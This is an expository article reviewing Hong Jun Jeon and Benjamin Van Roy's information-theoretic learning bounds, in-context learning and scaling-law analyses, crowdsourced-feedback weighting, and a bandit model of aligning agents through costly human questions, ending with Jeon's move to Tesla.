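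max over ε of min(H_ε/T, ε) ≤ L_T ≤ min over ε of (H_ε/T + ε)

The upper bound counts the error from learning the rough copy once, then adds ε to every prediction for the missing detail. To use it, a theorist only has to find one good copy, usually θ with some noise added, and work out how much information it carries and how well it predicts. Using the upper bound loses little, because it is only twice the lower bound at the ε where H_ε/T and ε are equal.

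In linear regression with d unknown weights, T observations and noise variance σ², the leading term of the upper bound is (d/2T)·ln(T/(σ²d)). With 100 weights, 10,000 observations and σ² = 1, this term is 0.023, the same as for the single mean, because both cases have 100 observations per unknown number.

The bound in the monograph is too low when noise is high. For one weight, 100 observations and σ² = 100, it gives 0.00005 nats, whereas the true error is about 0.0035. The proof uses a value of ε that is too small by a factor of T. Correcting it adds at most d/(2T) to the bound, so the error still falls at nearly the same rate.

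### Deep networks

The same method works for data generated by a random neural network. In the monograph's main case, the network has L layers and P weights in all. The weights are independent, and their variance shrinks as the layers get wider, so that signals keep roughly the same size on their way through. The inputs are Gaussian, and the output has noise of variance σ². The error is then at most

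L_T ≤ (P/2T)·(1 + ln(1 + 2LT/(σ²P)))

Apart from the logarithm, this grows with the number of weights, whereas the earlier worst-case bounds grew with the number of weights times the depth. The extra factor of depth disappears because layers with random weights of this size do not, on average, amplify errors from earlier layers, as they can in the worst case. The errors from the separate layers therefore only add up.

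For a network with a million weights, ten layers and σ² = 1, the error bound is 0.043 nats after 100 million examples. After one million examples it is 2.0 nats, which is uninformative because a learner that had seen no data would have an error of at most 0.35 nats. Jeon and Van Roy acknowledge that this result cannot explain how networks learn from fewer examples than they have weights, which is much of what made deep learning puzzling.

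To explain that, they need a stronger assumption. They assume a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many units, whose output weights are drawn from a Dirichlet process, a prior that puts most of the total weight on a few units. A number K sets how widely the weight is spread. Sampling m units in proportion to their weight gives a rough copy of the network whose expected squared error is at most K/m, however many units the original has. With d inputs, the learner's error is then about dK/T, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of width. Jeon and colleagues had found in 2021 that, with a similar prior on deep networks, the data needed grows only linearly with depth and does not depend on width. Jeon also lists a 2022 NeurIPS paper with Van Roy, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning*, whose bounds grow at most linearly or quadratically with depth, depending on the class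 of network.

This explains how a huge network could be learnable, but only if a small one would have done nearly as well. The theorem does not address whether real data has that structure.

### Transformers and in-context learning

Words in a book depend on the words before them, so they are not independent samples. Earlier theories of sequential data usually assumed a mixing time, meaning that the influence of past data fades at a known rate. The error identity does not require this assumption, because the chain rule holds for any sequence.

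Jeon and Van Roy apply it to text produced by a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with random weights. Their bound grows with the number of weights times the depth, and since each layer adds weights, it grows with the square of the depth. The extra factor of depth comes from attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine words from different places. They could not show that attention leaves errors the same size on average, so they had to allow for each layer magnifying them.

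At realistic sizes the bound is very loose. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 2,048 tokens. With these dimensions the bound does not fall below one nat per token until the learner has seen roughly 120 trillion tokens, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion. The learner may need less data than this upper bound suggests, but the average-case theory has much the same problem with loose bounds here as the theories it was meant to replace.

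The analysis of in-context learning is more illuminating. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Jeon and Van Roy studied this in 2024 with Jason D. Lee and Qi Lei. In the monograph, Jeon and Van Roy treat each document as a task. All documents share some structure, and each also has parameters of its own. The log-loss on a token then has three parts:

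- randomness in the text, which would remain even for someone who knew exactly how it was produced
- meta error, from not yet knowing what the documents have in common
- intra-task error, from not yet knowing what is particular to this document

The meta error shrinks with the total amount of training text, whereas the intra-task error shrinks only as the current document gets longer. Their main example has N transformers, each with random weights. One of them, chosen at random, writes each document, and a few write most of them. With M documents of T tokens each, the bound on the learnable error is roughly

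(cost of learning the transformers in use) / (MT) + ln(N) / T

The first term becomes negligible with enough documents, because few transformers are in use. If the parameter R that controls their variety is 100, a million documents come from only about 920 different transformers. After that, the learner only has to identify which transformer generated the current document. Choosing among a million candidates takes at most 13.8 nats, which adds no more than 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. On this account, in-context learning can be fast because training has already taught the model how to do the task, and the prompt only has to identify it.

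The example assumes that every document comes from one of the N transformers, so it doesn't cover a prompt that sets a truly new task. It also describes the best possible predictor, which a trained language model may or may not approximate.

### Scaling laws

Language models keep getting better as developers add parameters and data. Jeon and Van Roy infer from this that the process that generates the text is more complex than any model yet fitted to it. They call this misspecification, and they use it to study how a developer should divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data.

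In their setting, the infinitely wide network with the Dirichlet prior generates the data, and the learner does Bayesian inference as if the network had a limited width. They conclude that the number of parameters and the number of examples should grow in proportion, up to logarithmic factors. They note that this agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues found in experiments on language models in 2022.

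The bounds above give a rough version of the argument. A model with n hidden units has about p = dn parameters, and its limited width leaves an error of about K/n, or dK/p. Learning from T examples adds an error of about dK/T. If the computation required is p times T, the total error is lowest when the two terms shrink together, so p and T should grow at the same rate.

If the weights were independent and the second term, the learning cost, were about p/T, as in the bound for finite networks, the same calculation would make the number of examples grow with the square of the number of parameters. The agreement with experiment therefore depends on the sparse prior. It is modest evidence for the theory as a whole, because many theories could reproduce proportional growth and a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs is very different from a transformer trained on text.

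### Wrong priors and real algorithms

A learner with the wrong prior can still do well if it gives some probability to every possibility that the true prior allows. Its total extra error is then at most a fixed number of nats, which matters less as predictions accumulate, though that number can be large. In the example of the single mean, a learner who expects θ to be near 5, with the same variance of 1, has an extra error of about 0.12 nats on average over the first 100 predictions, more than five times the original 0.023.

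If the prior rules out the truth, the error never goes away. In the regression problem with ten inputs and σ² = 1, a learner that is wrongly certain that one input has no effect keeps losing about 0.05 nats on every prediction, no matter how much data it gets. Assuming the wrong choice set causes the same kind of failure in reward learning.

The other large assumption is unlimited computation. Nobody can carry out exact Bayesian inference over the weights of a large network, so developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. There is theoretical reason to doubt that SGD could match the ideal learner. Jeon and colleagues report that two papers from 2020 proved that SGD needs an impractical number of examples or steps to learn every possible network with one hidden layer.

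Those proofs again concern the worst case, whereas Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy tested typical cases in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (2022). They generated data from random "teacher" networks with one hidden layer and used it to train "student" networks with Adam, a widely used variant of SGD. According to Jeon and Van Roy, the students needed data at the rate the theory predicts, provided the experimenters also chose the best width for the student.

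These experiments are the most direct evidence that the theory's limits matter in practice, because the student networks were trained with SGD, an algorithm people actually use. But the teachers were random networks of the kind the theory assumes, so the experiments test whether SGD can approximate the ideal learner, not whether real data resembles the prior. They also cover only networks with one hidden layer, while the transformer and in-context results, where a check would be most useful, concern much deeper ones. Jeon and Van Roy leave for future work the question of where SGD's performance differs from the theoretical limits.

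Jeon studied limited computation in another paper, *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, co-written with Saurabh Kumar, Van Roy and others. It is about systems that have to keep learning.

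## Learning from human feedback, and the move to Tesla

Most of Jeon's doctoral papers are theoretical, but he returned to human feedback in two papers from 2024. On his research page, he writes that the subject has interested him "throughout my research career" and has become more important as developers try to align deployed systems with human values. He also calls human feedback "expensive and time-prohibitive", and wants algorithms that extract as much information as possible from it. One paper is about getting more information from answers people have already given, and the other is about when an agent should ask a person a question.

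### Weighting the answers of a crowd

Developers who need human judgments often put the same question to several paid workers and average the answers. Averaging gives careless and careful workers the same weight, and it treats two workers who rely on the same source as independent. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to learn better weights from the workers' past answers. Jeon was the fourth of five authors, after Van Roy. The method estimates the consensus, defined as the average answer of an infinitely large crowd, without using any correct answers.

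For each worker, a model learns from past questions to predict that worker's answer from everybody else's. In the simplest version the model is a linear regression, which multiplies each of the other answers by a coefficient and adds up the results. Worker k then gets the weight

w_k = v·(1 − s_k) / ℓ_k

where s_k is the sum of the coefficients, ℓ_k is the variance of the prediction error, and v is how much the consensus varies from question to question. Careless workers make errors that nobody can predict, so a small ℓ_k is a sign of skill and raises the weight. But a worker may also be predictable because someone else makes the same mistakes. In that case s_k tends to be close to 1, which lowers the weight.

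Suppose v = 1 and there are three workers. Ann's errors have a variance of 0.5. Ben's and Cara's have a variance of 1.2 each and a covariance of 0.8, because they follow the same news source. The best prediction of Ann's answer is a quarter of Ben's plus a quarter of Cara's, with an error variance of 1, so her weight is (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5. The best prediction of Ben's answer is 0.174 times Ann's plus 0.739 times Cara's, with an error variance of 0.696. Ben's answer is easier to predict than Ann's, but mainly because Cara's answer helps predict it, and his weight is only (1 − 0.913)/0.696 = 0.125. Cara's weight is the same. The weighted sum has a mean squared error of 0.25, half that of the plain average.

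The three weights add up to 0.75 rather than 1, which pulls the estimate towards the typical answer, here zero. Much of the gain comes from this pull, since multiplying the plain average by two-thirds would already reduce its error from 0.5 to 0.33. Kagrecha and colleagues compare their method with an average that lacks this correction, which makes their method look a little better than it should in small crowds, though the correction hardly matters with a hundred workers.

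They prove that, under mild conditions, the predictions for all the workers, taken together, capture everything their answers could reveal about their skills and the links between them. If the errors are Gaussian, the formula gives exactly the weights someone would use if they already knew the skills and correlations, and the learned weights approach these as the number of questions grows.

In their simulations the errors were Gaussian, with about twice the variance of the consensus. Someone who knew each worker's skill could match the average of 100 workers with about 70, and someone who also knew how the workers' errors were correlated needed only about 20. The number fell to 20 partly because two simulated workers were as likely to err in opposite directions as in the same one, and a weighted sum can cancel opposite errors when it is known which workers make them.

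The learned weights beat averaging in crowds of 10, 20 and 30, regardless of the amount of past data, and matched the ideal weights when there was enough data. Expectation maximization, an established method that alternates between estimating the consensus answers and estimating the workers' errors, also matched the ideal weights with enough data, and did somewhat better than the learned weights with less. Kagrecha and colleagues prefer their own method because it can use neural networks, which could take into account the wording of a question or a worker's background and cope with workers who skip questions. They describe this version but don't test it. They also cite Cheng, Asi and Duchi's finding that weighting workers with the wrong model can be worse than averaging. Neural networks may reduce that risk, but the simulations can't show whether they do, because they use the right model.

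The method needs answers on a continuous scale, so it doesn't yet apply to the comparisons used to train language models. It is also designed to estimate the consensus, which is a problem when most people share a bias, as in the data Horter and colleagues used. A better estimate would then only reproduce the bias more accurately.

### An agent that pays for each question

Van Roy describes his research focus as reinforcement learning and alignment, and the second paper, *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024), combines the two. It studies an agent that starts out knowing neither how its environment works nor what the person wants. The agent also incurs a penalty for every question it asks, which the 2020 experiments did not include.

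They build on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose payoffs it doesn't know. Their "bandit alignment problem" follows a 2023 proposal by a group including Freedman, who had earlier studied wrong choice sets. The agent can pull an arm and see the outcome, or ask a person a question. The agent never observes the reward, which depends on both the outcome and the person's preferences. It can therefore learn what an arm does by pulling it, but can learn whether the person likes the result only by asking.

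In the version they analyse, arm a produces outcome 1 with probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise. A second number, θ, describes how much the person favours outcome 1 on that arm. The expected reward is

φ·θ + (1 − φ)·(1 − θ)

An arm with φ = 0.9 is thus worth 0.74 if θ = 0.8, but only 0.18 if θ = 0.1. A question about the arm gets a "yes" with probability θ and always has a reward of −1. Every φ and θ is initially uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 16 arms, the best one is worth about 0.80 on average and a random one 0.50, so a random pull adds an average of about 0.30 to the agent's regret and a question adds about 1.80. Jeon and Van Roy call an algorithm inadequate if its total regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps.

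Thompson sampling, an algorithm from 1933 that works well on ordinary bandits, fails this test. At each step, the agent draws one possible state of the world from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that state were true. It therefore takes an action only if that action might be the best. Here, a question earns −1 and an arm never earns less than 0, so a question is not the best action in any possible state, and the agent never asks one. It learns what every arm does but nothing about what the person wants, and the expected reward of each arm stays at 0.50 forever.

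Jeon and Van Roy say that this agent picks arms uniformly at random. That seems wrong for three or more arms, because an arm with a very predictable outcome is more likely than the others to be the best in the sampled world. It is also more likely to be the worst, so the agent gains nothing by favoring it, and their conclusion still holds.

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, weighs what an action costs against what it teaches. The agent chooses the mixture of actions with the lowest value of

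(expected regret)² / (information gained about φ and θ)

where the information is the same mutual information that runs through Jeon's dissertation. At the start, a pull and a question each yield 0.19 nats, and the pull is much cheaper, so the agent pulls. Now suppose it has pulled every arm 100 times without asking anything. Another pull yields only about 0.005 nats, and the ratio is lowest if the agent asks a question about 15% of the time. As it learns the person's preferences, questions yield less as well and it asks fewer of them.

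The ratio treats all information about φ and θ as equally useful. An arm that produces each outcome half the time is worth 0.50 whatever the person wants, but the first question about it counts as much as the first question about any other arm.

Jeon and Van Roy prove that, with A actions including the questions, the regret after T steps is at most

√(33·ln(4T)) · A^(3/4) · T^(3/4)

The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step approaches zero. But with 16 arms and 16 questions, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, two per step, for roughly the first billion steps, so it gives little information about the actual regret over that period.

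The proof compares information-directed sampling with a repaired form of Thompson sampling, which picks an arm in the usual way but occasionally asks about it instead of pulling it. The proof bounds the ratio for this simpler algorithm, so the same guarantee applies to it if the chance of asking is set to suit the number of steps. The theory therefore shows that an agent has to value questions for the information they provide, but not that it needs information-directed sampling to do so.

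### The toy experiment and the case against current methods

Jeon and Van Roy's experiment used 16 arms and averaged the results over ten random problems. The comparison was with two "explore then exploit" agents, which try all 32 actions equally often for 3,200 or 16,000 steps and then always choose the arm that looks best. The experiment did not include Thompson sampling or its repaired form.

They report the regret only in plots. For information-directed sampling, it eventually grew at about the rate of √t, slower than the proven bound, and they conjecture that a better proof would confirm this rate. Their reference line, 16√t, reaches about 2,000 at step 16,000. The rules of the problem imply that exploring all actions equally adds about 1.05 to the regret per step, so the agent with the longer exploration phase would have accumulated nearly 17,000 by then. Both agents with an exploration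 phase went on to accumulate regret in proportion to time, because they had settled on the wrong arm in some of the problems.

That steady loss was probably small. After 100 tries of each action, an agent's estimate of each probability is typically within about five percentage points, so if it picks the wrong action, that action is usually almost as good as the best one. Most of the regret presumably came from the long exploration phases. A shorter phase might have done much better, but the experiment included only these two lengths.

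Jeon and Van Roy use these results to criticize how companies align language models. They see post-training (the stage in which developers adjust a model to what users want) as an explore-then-exploit method. Developers collect human feedback without properly weighing its cost, then deploy a model that explores no further. Jeon and Van Roy consider it almost certain that the exploration phase will miss "fatal edge cases". They also reject repeating the cycle at regular intervals, because the regret of an agent that keeps asking at a fixed rate grows in proportion to time.

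Jeon and Van Roy make two objections to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework co-created by Dragan in which a robot helps a person whose reward function it doesn't know. The framework assumes that the person and the robot both fully understand the environment, but Jeon and Van Roy think neither people nor a superintelligent system will. They also argue that its mathematical form leads researchers towards planning methods that don't scale. They propose an agent that explores the world and the person's preferences at the same time and counts questions as a penalty. This extends the advice in the 2020 Broader Impact statement to agents that are also uncertain about the world.

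A toy bandit can support part of this case. One counterexample proves that Thompson sampling is not a general solution when an agent must give up reward to learn what someone wants, and the reason it fails doesn't depend on the size of the problem. The objection to asking at regular intervals is weaker. An agent that asks one question every 10,000 steps loses at most 0.0002 per step by asking, so its regret is linear but too small to be much of a reason to stop. Real preferences also change, unlike those of the person in the toy problem, and an agent that gradually stopped asking would miss the change.

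The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether information-directed sampling would make a large AI system safer. Learning about one arm gives the agent no information about the others, so the problem leaves out generalization, which language models depend on. More seriously, the agent can always try again after a bad pull, and even the worst possible pull carries a smaller penalty than asking a question, so the agent acts first and asks later. That order would be dangerous if a single action could do irreversible harm. A large enough penalty for such harm would change the agent's behaviour, but only if its prior allowed for the harm.

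The rule would also need an estimate of how much can be learned from each action, which is easy to compute for coin flips but hard for a neural network. Jeon and Van Roy point to epinets, additions to a neural network that estimate how uncertain it is. Two months later, Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, used one on Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video service, to decide when to show content with little viewing history. Jeon's co-authors were all at Meta. The paper reports that the epinet increased traffic and made engagement more efficient. This is evidence that such methods can run on a large commercial system, but the algorithm was an approximate form of Thompson sampling rather than this rule. Thompson sampling can work there because showing people a video also reveals whether they want to watch it, so no separate question is needed.

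### Tesla

Van Roy's list of former students is the source for Jeon's move to Tesla, but it doesn't include his job title or describe his work there. The online bibliography *Hong Jun Jeon* has one entry for 2025, the published version of a continual learning paper he and his co-authors first posted in 2023. Neither that bibliography nor Jeon's own publication list includes any research from Tesla.
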